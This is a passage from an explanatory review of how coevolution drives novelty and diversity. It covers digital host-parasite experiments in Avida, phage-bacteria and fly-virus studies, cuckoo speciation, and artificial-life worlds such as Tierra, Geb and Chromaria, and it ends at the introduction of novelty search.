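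Finally, the hosts became more evolvable. The researchers took the most common host from the end of each run and tried every possible change to a single instruction. They counted the mutations that switched the host from one function to another without changing the number of functions it performed. Such a switch lets a host escape its parasites in one step. Otherwise, it has to add a new function and later lose the old one, and the old parasites can still infect it in between. Switching mutations were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. These hosts also performed more complex functions, which might have explained the difference, but they were still more evolvable when the researchers compared pairs of hosts that performed the same functions. A host doesn't benefit directly from mutations it has not yet had, but lineages that could switch easily were more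 likely to survive the next wave of parasites.

### Rewards in place of parasites

Avida populations can also evolve EQU without parasites if the designers reward the steps towards it. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues gave programs extra processor time for performing EQU or any of eight simpler functions, with larger rewards for harder functions. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, compared with 17 of 50 with parasites. That difference could be due to chance, and the two experiments used different reward schemes, so the figures do not show which method works better.

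The 2003 experiment shows how a population reaches such a difficult function. The first programs to perform a complex function differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but from the original ancestor by many more, and these earlier mutations were also crucial. Complex functions evolved only when selection also favoured simpler ones, though no particular simpler function was essential. Some mutations that were harmful when they appeared later became stepping stones to more valuable functions.

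The rewards were a curriculum written by people, who had to rank the functions by difficulty in advance and set the rewards accordingly. With parasites, nobody had to do this, because the parasites made each function less beneficial to hosts as it became common. That would be an advantage in a domain where nobody knows the right order. But the designers of the parasite experiment still chose the nine functions and let hosts sustain themselves by performing any of them, so hosts always had an alternative.

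### A virus that gained a second receptor

Real bacteria also accumulate genetic changes faster when they live with viruses than when they live alone, and faster still when there are several kinds of virus, McDonald reports. Faster genetic change does not necessarily produce a new ability, but one well-studied virus does gain one.

Phage λ (lambda) is a virus that infects *E. coli* by attaching to LamB, a protein on the surface of the cell. In laboratory cultures, about one λ population in four evolves the ability to use a second protein, OmpF, which takes four mutations in the viral gene *J*. Meanwhile, the bacteria evolve resistance through mutations in the gene *malT*, which leave them with much less LamB. *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes* (Gupta, Zaman and colleagues, 2022) investigates whether this resistance helps the virus evolve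 the ability to use OmpF.

They chose ten mutations that often appear on the way to OmpF, which gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible combinations, and managed to build 671 of them. They mixed these variants with the original virus, let them all compete for four hours on one type of host, and used DNA sequencing to measure how each variant's numbers had changed. A variant's fitness was

$$s = \ln\frac{N_4}{N_0} - \ln\frac{A_4}{A_0},$$

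where $N$ is the number of viruses of that variant, $A$ is the number of original viruses, and the subscripts give the time in hours. A variant that multiplied twentyfold while the original multiplied tenfold would score $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The team obtained fitness values for 580 variants on the original bacteria and 131 on the resistant ones.

On the landscape for the original bacteria, each additional mutation tended to help less than the one before, while on the landscape for resistant bacteria, fitness followed an S-shaped curve and levelled off higher up. Whether two mutations worked well together also depended on the host. In simulations, the virus was more likely to evolve to use OmpF if it began on the original bacteria's landscape and later moved to the resistant bacteria's than if it stayed on either one. This was true for all nine switching times the team tried, and statistically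 clear for seven. But the simulations needed a fitness value for every combination of mutations, so the team filled each gap with the average of the neighbouring variants. For resistant bacteria, this meant estimating 893 of the 1,024 values. The result held up in checks on these estimates, but the experiments with living viruses are more convincing.

In one of these, Gupta and colleagues used frozen samples from a population in which λ had evolved to use the new receptor to work out the order of its mutations. The first mutation gave the virus an advantage on the original bacteria but a disadvantage on resistant ones. The second helped only on resistant bacteria. Selection would therefore have worked against the first mutation if the bacteria had been resistant from the start, and would not have favoured the second if they had never become resistant.

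The virus also influenced when resistance evolved. Resistant bacteria had a clear advantage over ordinary ones against the improved virus, but no significant advantage against the original. The virus's first improvement therefore favoured resistance, which in turn favoured the virus's next step. The two fitness landscapes are coupled, as in Kauffman and Johnsen's model.

Gupta and colleagues then reran the coevolution from different starting points. The virus evolved to use OmpF in 3 of the 12 populations that began with the original virus and the original bacteria, and in none of the 12 that began with resistant bacteria. This difference alone could easily be due to chance. The team instead compared the result of 0 in 12 with the rate of one in four from earlier work. At that rate, the probability of 12 failures in a row is $0.75^{12} \approx 0.03$.

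Stronger evidence comes from another 24 populations, which also began with resistant bacteria but with viruses only one or two mutations short of using OmpF. This time, the virus evolved to use OmpF in 16 of the 24. Resistant bacteria therefore do not always prevent the innovation, but they do hold back a virus that lacks the early mutations. Earlier work also found that λ loses its chance to innovate if the bacteria evolve even stronger resistance. An opponent that is too far ahead can stop the other side's progress, just as a reinforcement learning agent has nothing to learn from when all its attempts at a task fail.

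### Limits to the rise

Coevolution kept the hosts in the Avida experiment more complex than evolution alone did, but their complexity did not rise indefinitely. Zaman and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, starting with hosts and parasites that could perform only EQU. Complexity fell quickly at first, because the hosts could escape to simpler functions that no parasite performed. It then settled at about the same level as in the runs that started with NOT. This fits the explanation based on memory, since an untried function lets hosts escape whether it is harder or easier than their current one.

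The hosts had only nine functions to discover, and none was harder than EQU, so the experiment cannot show whether complexity would have continued to rise in a larger space. The runs were also short by evolutionary standards. Each lasted about 8,000 generations at the original host's rate of reproduction, a tenth of the length of Lenski's experiment with bacteria. The λ experiments lasted roughly 1,000 viral generations, and researchers were looking for a single innovation they already knew to be possible.

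Coevolution can also end early because one side dies out, as the parasites did in 12 of the 50 Avida runs. In *Osmotic conditions shape fitness gains and resistance mechanisms during E. coli*, Hunter, Lyall and colleagues (2026) coevolved *E. coli* with another virus, T4, for 36 days at three concentrations of dissolved substances, and four of the nine virus populations went extinct. Bacteria that evolved alone and viruses that evolved on bacteria that could not adapt consistently became fitter than their ancestors, but when the two coevolved, their fitness rose only slightly or even fell.

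The fitness tests in that study measured how well the viruses did on the original bacteria, and how fast the bacteria grew with few or no viruses present. The tests could miss improvements that helped only against the current opponent. All nine coevolved bacterial populations gained some resistance to the original virus, but they largely missed out on improvements in growth. None had mutations in three genes that often mutated in the bacteria that evolved alone, where those mutations probably sped up growth.

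## When coevolution increases variety and when it reduces it

Coevolution sometimes reduces a population's variety, when the first organisms with a new ability replace all the others. It can also let many types coexist. The outcome depends largely on whether a successful type loses its advantage as it becomes common.

### Rare types and arms races

Suppose a host population has two types, A and B, and each parasite can infect only the type it matches. A host's fitness is

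$$w = 1 - 0.5q,$$

where $q$ is the share of parasites that match it. If 80% of the parasites match A and 20% match B, then A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.9. B therefore leaves 1.5 times as many offspring per head. Even if B starts as only 10% of the hosts, it will be in the majority after six generations, provided the parasites stay the same. But parasites that match B now find more hosts and multiply. Once they make up 80% of the parasites, the scores reverse and A spreads again.

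This is negative frequency-dependent selection, which favours a type when it is rare and works against it when it is common. If the parasites followed the hosts without delay, A and B would settle at half the population each, and both would score 0.75. Real parasites take time to catch up, so the hosts can overshoot this balance and cycle between the two types. During a large swing, one type may become so rare that it disappears by chance. This form of selection also does not create a third type, though it would favour one, because a mutant that no parasite matched would start with a fitness of 1.

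An arms race can reduce variety. Suppose a mutant resists both kinds of parasite and this resistance has no drawbacks. The mutant scores 1 against any mixture of parasites, so it replaces A and B in what biologists call a selective sweep. Parasites that overcome the new resistance then sweep through their own population. Both sides improve, but each may consist mostly of one type at any moment. Jdeed, Kravchuk and Tikunova (2025), in *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, reviewed more than fifty studies of bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them. They concluded that arms races generally leave the hosts less diverse, unless the drawbacks of resistance are large enough that susceptible bacteria can still compete. Evolved computer programs that fight each other can also become more alike.

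In the example, a resistant mutant that gave up 0.3 of its fitness would score 0.7. It could not displace A and B while the parasites were evenly split, because A and B would each score 0.75. Something similar seems to happen in cultures of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Dennehy (2012), in *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?*, describes experiments in which the bacteria at first evolved to resist more and more phages, and the phages to infect more and more bacteria. Both trends then levelled off and selection began to fluctuate. Some populations did produce bacteria that resisted every phage, or phages that could infect every bacterium, so the necessary mutations were available, but their costs probably stopped them from taking over.

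Resistance to a phage can make a bacterium worse at other things, and how much worse can depend on which part of the bacterium the phage attaches to. Jdeed and colleagues describe a study of six phages that infect *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Some attach to pili, hair-like structures that help the bacterium move. Bacteria can escape these phages by growing fewer pili, but then they swim less well. Selection fluctuated with these phages, while those that attach to molecules in the outer membrane entered arms races with the bacteria. Similar trade-offs help explain why Zaman and colleagues' digital hosts kept separate family lines for nearly the whole run, since each extra function exposed a host to more parasites.

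### Fruit flies and an inherited virus

In *Host–virus interactions dominate fitness and conceal additive genetic variation*, Belyi, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how much depends on the particular pairing of host and parasite. They studied fruit flies and the sigma virus, which parents pass to offspring through eggs and sperm. They crossed ten virus strains into nine inbred fly lines and tested all 90 combinations. On average, infected mothers passed the virus to 85% of their offspring and infected fathers to 26%.

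Suppose, with invented numbers, that virus X infects 90% of the offspring of fly line 1 and 30% of the offspring of line 2, while virus Y does the opposite. Each line and each virus then averages 60%, so neither line is more resistant overall and neither virus is more infectious overall. All the variation in infection rates comes from which virus is paired with which line.

The real result was less extreme. Genetic differences among the flies and viruses explained a little over half of the variation in transmission, and most of this genetic part came from the pairing:

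| Source of genetic variation in transmission | From mothers | From fathers |
|---|---|---|
| Particular pairing of fly and virus | 63% | 62% |
| Fly line alone | 30% | 15% |
| Virus strain alone | 7% | 23% |

The pairing therefore explained about a third of all the variation in transmission. It mattered less for some other outcomes. It explained 47% of the genetic variation in the amount of virus in females, but the team could not detect any effect in males. No fly line resisted every strain, not even the one with the resistant versions of all three known resistance genes. One virus strain from Florida spread well in most lines but poorly in two that carried the resistant version of the *p62* gene.

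This is consistent with lasting variety, because selection can steadily favour a type only if it does better on average across the opponents it meets. When fitness depends mostly on the pairing of fly and virus, a change in the mixture of viruses also changes which flies do best. Belyi and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of flies with a resistance gene and two types of virus, one of which could escape the resistance. Where the types persisted, their shares either swung back and forth indefinitely or gradually settled, and the pairing usually explained most of the genetic variation in fitness. Under most settings they tried, however, at least one type disappeared and coevolution stopped. The settings that produced swings overlapped with measurements from wild flies.

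The experiment does not show that rare types have an advantage. *Dynamism under the hood* (Graham and Chang van Oordt, 2026) points out that other kinds of selection can also preserve variety, for example when conditions differ from place to place. It recommends following types in nature over time, or running time-shift experiments, in which hosts face parasites from their own past, present and future. In a pure arms race, hosts should resist past parasites best and future ones worst. If selection fluctuates, an old parasite may do well again because the hosts have stopped defending against it.

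The virus strains also came from several countries, so the flies and viruses that meet in one wild population may differ in other ways. When the team used only the seven British strains, the pairing of fly and virus remained the largest genetic influence on transmission. But in France and Germany in the 1980s, a virus type that escapes *p62* largely replaced the sensitive type within about a decade, which is close to a sweep.

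Comparing familiar and unfamiliar viruses gives better evidence that coevolution itself increases variety. *Host-pathogen coevolution increases genetic variation in susceptibility to infection* studied four species of fruit fly, each with its own sigma virus. The flies showed more genetic variation in susceptibility to their own species' virus than to the other species' viruses. General differences in health presumably don't explain this, because they would have affected susceptibility to both kinds of virus.

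An enemy can apparently help preserve variety without evolving. Romo Bechara, Bardeskar and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic and phenotypic diversification of Pseudomonas aeruginosa during sustained exposure*, grew bacteria for 60 days with or without a single-celled predator. They supplied fresh predators every day, so the predators had little chance to adapt. Without predators, many mutations had spread to at least 95% of the population, a sign of sweeps. With predators, more mutations were at intermediate frequencies. But these mutations might belong to lineages that were still competing, one of which would have won in a longer experiment.

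### Space, migration and trade-offs

In laboratory cultures, coevolution between bacteria and phages often ends with the bacteria resistant and the phages unable to respond. Many mutations let a bacterium escape by losing or changing the molecule to which the phage attaches, but the phage needs a much more specific change to respond. Dennehy cites an estimate by Richard Lenski and Bruce Levin that a suitable phage mutant would take more than seven years to appear in a 15 ml culture.

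When *E. coli* and the phage T7 coevolve in well-mixed cultures, they typically stop after about 1.5 cycles. The bacteria evolve resistance, the phages overcome it, and the bacteria then evolve resistance that the phages do not overcome. In *Multistep diversification in spatiotemporal bacterial-phage coevolution*, Shaer Tamar and Kishony (2022) gave the same two organisms room to spread by placing a mixture of them at the centre of each of four 14 cm plates of soft agar. The bacteria swam outwards and the phages spread after them. After seven days, the researchers moved small samples to fresh plates for another eight days.

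Bacterial growth made the plates brighter in photographs, and phages made them darker again by bursting the cells. Individual places on the plates went through up to 12 of these cycles in the first week, with a median of two. Plates without phages showed no repeated cycles. The figures of 12 and 1.5 are not directly comparable, because a patch can grow and collapse when existing types move in, without any new mutation.

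The organisms collected at the end are stronger evidence of evolution. Shaer Tamar and Kishony tested 94 bacterial and 112 phage samples against each other, along with the original strains, in more than 11,000 pairings. They found at least 9 classes of bacteria and 12 of phages, grouped by which opponents they could resist or infect. Many of the classes evolved independently on more than one plate. Earlier researchers had found changes at only one position in one phage gene in well-mixed cultures. On the plates, the phages mutated in several genes, and the bacteria evolved resistance through two genes that nobody had linked to T7.

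In a well-mixed culture, the best mutant competes with every other bacterium and can soon replace them all, whereas on a plate it competes mainly with its neighbours. Susceptible bacteria survive elsewhere on the plate, so phages also survive and may have time to evolve a response. Films that bacteria form on the walls of a well-mixed vessel can also offer some shelter. Dennehy reports that when researchers prevented these films by repeatedly moving the culture to new vessels, the phages died out.

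Migration brings separated types back into contact, so they face opponents they have not adapted to. Too much migration would recreate the well-mixed culture, but without any, coevolution might stall in each patch. There is no exact threshold, and some well-mixed cultures do keep coevolving. Dennehy describes a six-month experiment with the cyanobacterium *Synechococcus* in which bacteria and phage went through at least four cycles of adaptation and each evolved into several types.

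Trade-offs can maintain variety even after types meet again. Some of the T7 phages became better at infecting evolved bacteria but much worse at infecting the original ones. If no phage is best on every host, several phages can coexist as long as several hosts do. Other phages on the same plates evolved to infect more hosts, as in an arms race. Variety and improvement can therefore increase together, at least over two weeks.

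Laboratory experiments may exaggerate how much coevolution goes on in nature. Rodriguez-Valera and Martin-Cuadrado (2026), in *The Zoetrope effect in phage evolution*, argue that many wild phages hardly change. A phage genome from human faeces about 1,300 years old is 97.7% identical to that of phages living today on another continent. They think the great diversity of phages consists largely of lineages in a stable balance with their hosts. Similar genomes don't rule out continued coevolution, because a single mutation can change which bacteria a phage infects. But the coexistence of many types isn't evidence that new ones are still appearing, and a stable population would score high on diversity and low on novelty.

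### Whether coevolution produces more species

Types within a species can keep interbreeding and merge again, whereas separate species generally do not. Coevolution could therefore increase variety within a species without increasing the number of species. In 1964, Paul Ehrlich and Peter Raven proposed an influential account of how coevolution could also produce new species. A plant evolves a new chemical defence, escapes the insects that eat it and gives rise to many new species. An insect eventually overcomes the defence and gives rise to many species that feed on these plants. Biologists call this "escape and radiate".

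It is hard to establish whether this happens often. Yoder (2025), in *Don't ask "when is it coevolution?" — ask "how?"*, notes that researchers have rarely shown two wild species adapting to each other at the same time. Even for monarch butterflies and the poisonous milkweeds they eat, researchers measured selection on the butterflies 16 years after measuring it on the plants. In 2014, Hembry, Yoder and Goodman reviewed the evidence linking coevolution to the formation of new species and found it very limited.

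Some of the best evidence that coevolution can increase variety comes from brood-parasitic cuckoos, which leave other birds to raise their young. *Coevolution with hosts underpins speciation in brood-parasitic cuckoos* (Langmore, Grealy and colleagues, 2024) studies Australasian bronze-cuckoos, whose chicks push the host's eggs or young out of the nest. Some hosts have evolved to recognise and throw out odd-looking chicks. The cuckoo chicks that survive are those that look most like the host's own, so cuckoos that use different hosts come to look different.

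In northern Queensland, little bronze-cuckoos use two species of small songbird as hosts. DNA, some of it from old museum eggshells, shows that the cuckoos have split into two subspecies, one for each host. *What's that in my nest?* (2024) reports that geographic separation cannot explain the split, since both hosts live in the same area. The paper also reports that, across the whole cuckoo family, the lineages most harmful to their hosts split into new species more often than less harmful or non-parasitic ones.

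Forming species faster does not necessarily lead to more species, because species also die out. Krüger, Sorenson and Davies (2009), in *Does coevolution promote species richness in parasitic cuckoos?*, estimated the rates of speciation and extinction from the number and age of living species. In relative units, parasitic cuckoos formed species at a rate of 0.40 and lost them at 0.38, while cuckoos that raise their own young formed them at 0.15 and lost them at 0.09. The net rate was about four times higher in the non-parasitic cuckoos. Extinction rates are difficult to estimate from living species, and brood parasitism evolved only three times in cuckoos, which leaves few independent cases to compare. Still, an arms race could plausibly speed up extinction as well as speciation, because a cuckoo that depends on a few hosts is in danger if those hosts evolve a defence it can't overcome.

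Parasites can also make their hosts more varied. According to *Does coevolution with a shared parasite drive hosts to partition their defences* (Caves, Stevens and Spottiswoode, 2017), brood parasitism often leads females of the same host species to lay eggs that look different from one another's. A parasite's egg that matches one female's eggs will then stand out in another's nest. Rarity may help here too, because few parasites copy an unusual egg.

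### Which interactions push populations apart

Mathematical models suggest that coevolution's effect on variety depends on how the species interact. *Not all species interactions are (co)evolved equal* (Yoder, 2010) describes simulations of two coevolving species that live in many populations linked by migration. Local conditions and chance made the populations differ even without coevolution. Yoder and Scott Nuismer tracked one trait in each species, such as the strength of a defence, and measured how much coevolution changed the variety in that trait.

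An arms race had almost no effect on variety, because the traits became larger in every population. For example, if three populations of snails had shells 4, 5 and 6 mm thick and each added 4 mm, the shells would be much thicker but no more varied. Competition for resources often increased variety, because it favoured individuals that differed from their competitors. Variety usually fell when two species helped each other and did best if their traits matched.

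These simulations did not include the formation of new species. Zeng and Hembry added it in *Coevolution-induced stabilizing and destabilizing selection shapes species richness in clade co-diversification*, using a model where individuals move around a grid and populations become separate species once their genes differ enough. Hosts could live without parasites, but not vice versa. An arms race reduced the number of host species and had no clear effect on the number of parasite species. When parasites did best by matching their hosts, the number of parasite species often rose.

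Zeng and Hembry explain this through migration. If the best local trait stays much the same, newcomers with a different trait do badly, so populations exchange few genes and diverge. In an arms race, the best trait keeps changing, so residents have less of an advantage over newcomers, and populations mix genes and stay similar. The model assumes that species form because migration is limited, so it would not capture bronze-cuckoos splitting while they live in the same place. Together, the two models suggest that an arms race alone produces little variety, even if it lasts a long time.

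### Climate and geology

The rival to the Red Queen is the Court Jester hypothesis, which Anthony Barnosky named in 1999. It attributes major evolutionary changes mainly to changes in the physical environment, such as climate shifts, movements of the Earth's crust and asteroid impacts, which occur regardless of how well species have adapted to each other. For example, the rate at which birds have diversified correlates with global temperature.

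Barnosky thought the two hypotheses might be compatible and apply at different scales, similar to the proposal Solé reports. The processes they describe could also work together. A new mountain range may divide a population, and coevolution with different local enemies may then cause the two halves to diverge. Yoder suggests that an interaction that reduces variety within a species could make the species more likely to split once such a barrier appears. Coevolution may therefore have played a part even where there is a correlation with climate, though a close match between two species doesn't show that coevolution caused either of them to form.

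### Cooperation as a source of novelty

Mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species, can also produce new traits. Charles Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lies at the bottom of a tube about a foot long, and predicted that a moth with a tongue of ten or eleven inches must exist. A longer tongue gets the moth more nectar, while a longer tube makes the moth press against the flower, so that more pollen sticks to it. Dennehy describes the result as repeated adaptation on both sides, even though each species needs the other. Despite their extreme lengths, the tongue and tube are still only an exploratory novelty in Taylor's sense.

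Other mutualisms have produced new structures or abilities. Some acacias grow food and shelter for ants, which defend the tree, and Yoder reports that these traits probably appeared after the relationship began. Some phages carry useful genes into a bacterium when they insert their genomes, so the bacterium can gain an ability in one step instead of evolving it. But partners that need to fit each other can also keep each other uniform, as the simulations of matching traits showed.

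### Conditions for variety

No single experiment has tested all the conditions that seem to matter. The evidence suggests that coevolution is most likely to increase or preserve variety when:

- a type becomes less successful as it becomes common, because opponents adapt to it or because similar individuals compete for the same resources
- there are several ways to succeed, such as different hosts to exploit or different defences to use
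- being good against every opponent carries a high enough cost that specialists can survive
- populations are partly separated, with enough migration to bring new opponents but not enough for one type to replace all the others
- populations are large enough, and swings in their makeup small enough, that rare types do not disappear by chance
- both sides can keep producing useful new types, and do so at least as fast as old ones die out.

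## Artificial worlds built to evolve without end, and why they level off

Zaman and colleagues' digital hosts could not evolve anything harder than EQU because the designers had fixed the list of nine functions. Some researchers have built artificial worlds with no such list. The organisms are often programs, and the only test is whether they survive and copy themselves. If organisms keep creating new problems for each other, new kinds of organism might keep appearing without anyone planning them.

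### Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) introduced Tierra, whose organisms are programs that compete for processor time and for space in a memory of about 60,000 instructions. Tierra runs each program for a short turn. Once the memory is 80% full, Tierra starts deleting programs, mostly the oldest ones and those that keep causing errors. Programs mutate through copying mistakes and random changes to the memory. A program can write only to its own part of the memory, but it can read and run other programs' code.

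Ray started each run with one hand-written program of 80 instructions. This ancestor finds the markers at its beginning and end, calculates its length from them, reserves that much free memory and runs a routine that copies the program there.

Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, traced what evolved from it. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps. In one case, a mutation turned the marker at the start of the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only that much into its offspring. The offspring had no copying routine, but it searched the memory for one, found a neighbour's and ran that. When hosts became scarce, parasites could no longer find a routine within reach and died off. The hosts then recovered, and the two populations cycled.

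Hosts of 79 instructions then evolved resistance, and a 51-instruction parasite evolved a way around it. Hyper-parasites, which exploit parasites, evolved next. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control and replaces the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's, so the parasite's processor time goes into copying the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. Some of these shrank to 61 instructions and could reproduce only beside similar programs, because each needed a neighbour to redirect its jumps through the code. Finally, cheats of 27 instructions settled between the cooperating programs and captured the processor as it passed from one to the next.

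This arms race took about a billion steps. Ray had not programmed any of these roles. The parasites also preserved variety. In one comparison with mutation turned off, a community of 20 host sizes fell to 8 after 30 million steps. When a parasite was present from the start, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite.

But Tierra does level off. Ray repeated one setup with different random numbers, and in each run the programs shrank to a minimum length and stayed there however long the run continued. The lowest minimum was 22 instructions, and other runs stopped at 27 or 30. The 22-instruction program copied itself in 146 steps, compared with 839 for the ancestor's first copy. The longer ones had apparently reached lower fitness peaks.

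*Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) points out that Tierra selects only for fast copying, which favours short programs. The designer can offset this by giving longer programs more processor time. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (Standish) analyses a run of 6 billion steps with this setting, in which programs grew to as many as 526 instructions. Standish measured complexity by estimating how much of each program affected its interactions with others. The ancestor's complexity was about 70 instructions, and none of the other 25 types exceeded it. One late type was 397 instructions long but had a complexity of only about 34.

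### Polyworld and Geb

In other worlds, the organisms are simulated animals with neural networks for brains. Those in Polyworld forage and fight, and the complexity of their brain activity rose as they evolved. *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011) found that selection, rather than a random walk like Gould's, drove changes in complexity within single species, though not always upwards.

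Geb has the strongest claim to open-endedness under activity statistics. Its agents move around a grid, and their success depends almost entirely on how they interact. They have evolved to follow, fight, flee from and mimic one another. Channon reports in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* that Geb was the first artificial world to pass Bedau and colleagues' test for unbounded activity. It is also the only one to pass a stricter version, which repeatedly resets the neutral shadow to match the real population. In *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros and Stanley (2014) doubt that passing such a test shows an explosion of complexity like the one on Earth.

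### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra needed a hand-written ancestor. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) instead started with 131,072 programs, each 64 random bytes, in a language with ten commands. In each round, the software paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as one program and split it again. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners. If one happened to copy itself over its partner, both copies could then do the same to others. Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs.

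Self-copying programs took over about as often without mutation, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues credited the interactions between programs. In *BFF*, a follow-up from the same group at Google, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) revised this explanation using a detector that could recognise a self-copying program before it spread. With interactions, the first one appeared after about 5 million programs on average. With mutation alone, changing one byte in a hundred at each step, it took 4.1 million programs if half of the new bytes were commands, but 440 million if all byte values were equally likely. Interactions are therefore not an unusually good way to find self-copying programs, although the programs need interactions to spread.

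Evolution continued after copying began. In a version that used the instructions of the Z80, a real microprocessor, one kind of self-copying program often replaced another several times. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) added tasks to this version by dividing 524,288 random programs among 32 niches and assigning each niche a polynomial (a formula such as $x^2 + 3x$) to calculate. Calculating it correctly gave a program more chances to interact, but the program still had to evolve a way to copy itself.

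The first successful copiers used all 32 of their bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Later, a type that needed only a few bytes to copy itself took over, which left room for calculation, and the number of solved tasks rose again. This type also took over when there were no tasks, but more slowly, so the tasks sped up a change in how programs reproduced. Because the designers of this world set goals for the programs, it cannot show that programs left to themselves would keep finding new things to do.

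### Four proposed conditions

Soros and Stanley proposed four conditions that any world must meet for evolution to be open-ended:

1. Organisms must meet some non-trivial standard before they can reproduce. On Earth, they must be able to build a copy of themselves.
2. New organisms must create new ways to meet the standard. Giraffes, for example, could evolve only once there were trees.
3. Organisms must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
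4. The possible size and complexity of organisms must have no limit in principle.

They left open whether these conditions are enough. The conditions don't include competition, and their world, Chromaria, has none. Its creatures are coloured shapes that start at the centre of a flat world with a colourful border. Each has one chance to settle and succeeds only where the colours it senses roughly match its own. Every creature that settles eventually reproduces, and its body stays in place, so a creature with new colours gives later creatures a new kind of place to settle.

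To remove the second condition, Soros and Stanley made the creatures unable to sense each other, which left only the original border and background to match. In each of two worlds, they compared five of these altered runs with five normal ones, each lasting 50,000 reproductions. The population spread to new places and colours in every normal run and in none of the altered ones. They measured diverse behaviour by the variance in the creatures' positions. In one world, this averaged 1,273 in normal runs and 380 in altered runs. In the other, it averaged 1,579 in normal runs and 625 in altered runs.

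The second condition clearly matters in Chromaria, but this is not very surprising, because creatures that cannot sense each other have fewer places to settle, and the measure of diversity depends on where they go. The runs were also too short to show whether normal evolution would have levelled off later.

This experiment did not test the other three conditions. Soros, Cheney and Stanley later varied the first condition in *How The Strictness Of The Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (2016). They concluded that evolution is sensitive to how strict the standard is, and that designers can easily overlook this when a world has no explicit standard.

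### Explanations for the plateau

Most artificial evolutionary systems still reach a plateau in complexity, according to *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025). The usual explanation for Tierra and Avida, which Standish gives, is that the organisms soon exhaust the possibilities of a simple environment. Experiments partly support this. Complexity rose in Avida when designers rewarded a series of calculations, and extra tasks can also help in Cicala and colleagues' world, which has separate niches. When 5% of interactions crossed between niches, programs that had solved easy polynomials could spread and evolve solutions to harder ones. With no contact between niches, programs solved only the simplest type, $ax + b$, and too much contact also made them less likely to solve the harder tasks. But adding tasks only raises the limit on complexity without removing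 it, because someone still has to write the tasks.

In Tierra, the organisms create tasks for each other, but the designer's rules limit how they can interact. Parasites could evolve only because Ray let programs run each other's code. No predator could evolve to overwrite its prey, because programs cannot write to each other's memory. Soros and Stanley suspect that a world where predators merely bump into prey may also offer too few new opportunities. A direct test would allow more kinds of interaction and change nothing else. Chromaria's altered runs instead stopped creatures from sensing each other at all, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

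Organisms may also need to create new niches, as in Soros and Stanley's second condition. The Chromaria experiment supports this, but a newer one suggests that it is not enough. *Genesis* (Sharma, 2026) describes a world with no fitness function, where evolutionary activity continued in 7 of 12 runs. In a controlled test, letting organisms alter their surroundings did not by itself raise complexity above its plateau. Preliminary evidence suggests that their structures began to diversify when the software also protected new species.

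Fragile code may also make these worlds level off, since almost any mutation breaks an ordinary program. Ray therefore gave Tierra only 32 instructions and made jumps search for a matching marker rather than use an exact address. The Z80 experiments suggest that ordinary machine code is better suited to evolution than Ray feared. Cicala and colleagues also found that the copiers that took over later survived mutations more often than the early ones, so robustness can evolve.

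The choice of language still matters. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw self-copying programs arise in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, although hand-written ones spread when the team added them. The shortest they could write was 60 bytes, much longer than the first ones to arise in other languages. All this evidence is about how copying begins and improves, so it does not establish that fragile code causes the later plateau. Fragile code may contribute, since Tierra's populations got stuck at different program lengths.

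Finally, the worlds may be too small or the runs too short, though more time did not help Ray's shrinking programs, and more space alone did not help Cicala and colleagues' programs with hard tasks. Even when their whole population worked on a single task, with 32 times as many programs as in one niche, it solved only the simplest polynomials.

Channon tested the effect of size in Geb by varying the length of the world and the maximum number of neurons per agent. Channon measured complexity by counting the different genes involved in building an agent's brain. Raising either limit alone eventually stopped increasing the complexity of the most complex agents, but raising both together kept increasing it as far as Channon could test. *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) cites this work as evidence that computing power partly limits artificial worlds. However, complexity grew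 only with the logarithm of these limits, so each doubling of both the possible population and the number of neurons added about the same amount. If a doubling added one gene, ten more genes would require about a thousand times as many agents, each with a thousand times as many neurons.

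## Archives that keep many different solutions

Designers can maintain a varied population by storing different solutions in an archive and breeding from all of them, instead of relying on organisms to create niches for each other, as in Tierra or Chromaria. A search that keeps only the best solution so far may never find a better one.

### Stepping stones and deception

A stepping stone is a solution that has little value itself but can lead a search to a more valuable one. In Avida, a search that kept only the best program would have thrown away some of the mutations that led to EQU.

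*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) illustrates the problem with a maze designed by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley. A neural network steers a simulated robot, and evolution changes the network. Some dead ends lead almost to the exit, while the real route first leads away from it. If robots are scored by how close they get to the exit, those that enter these dead ends score well, and selection removes those that have started along the real route. Researchers call such a score deceptive because it points the search in the wrong direction.

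### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's solution was to ignore the distance to the exit and reward robots for ending up somewhere new. Their algorithm, novelty search, compares each robot's behaviour with that of the current population and with an archive of behaviours that were new when they first appeared. The novelty of a robot $x$ is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i),$$

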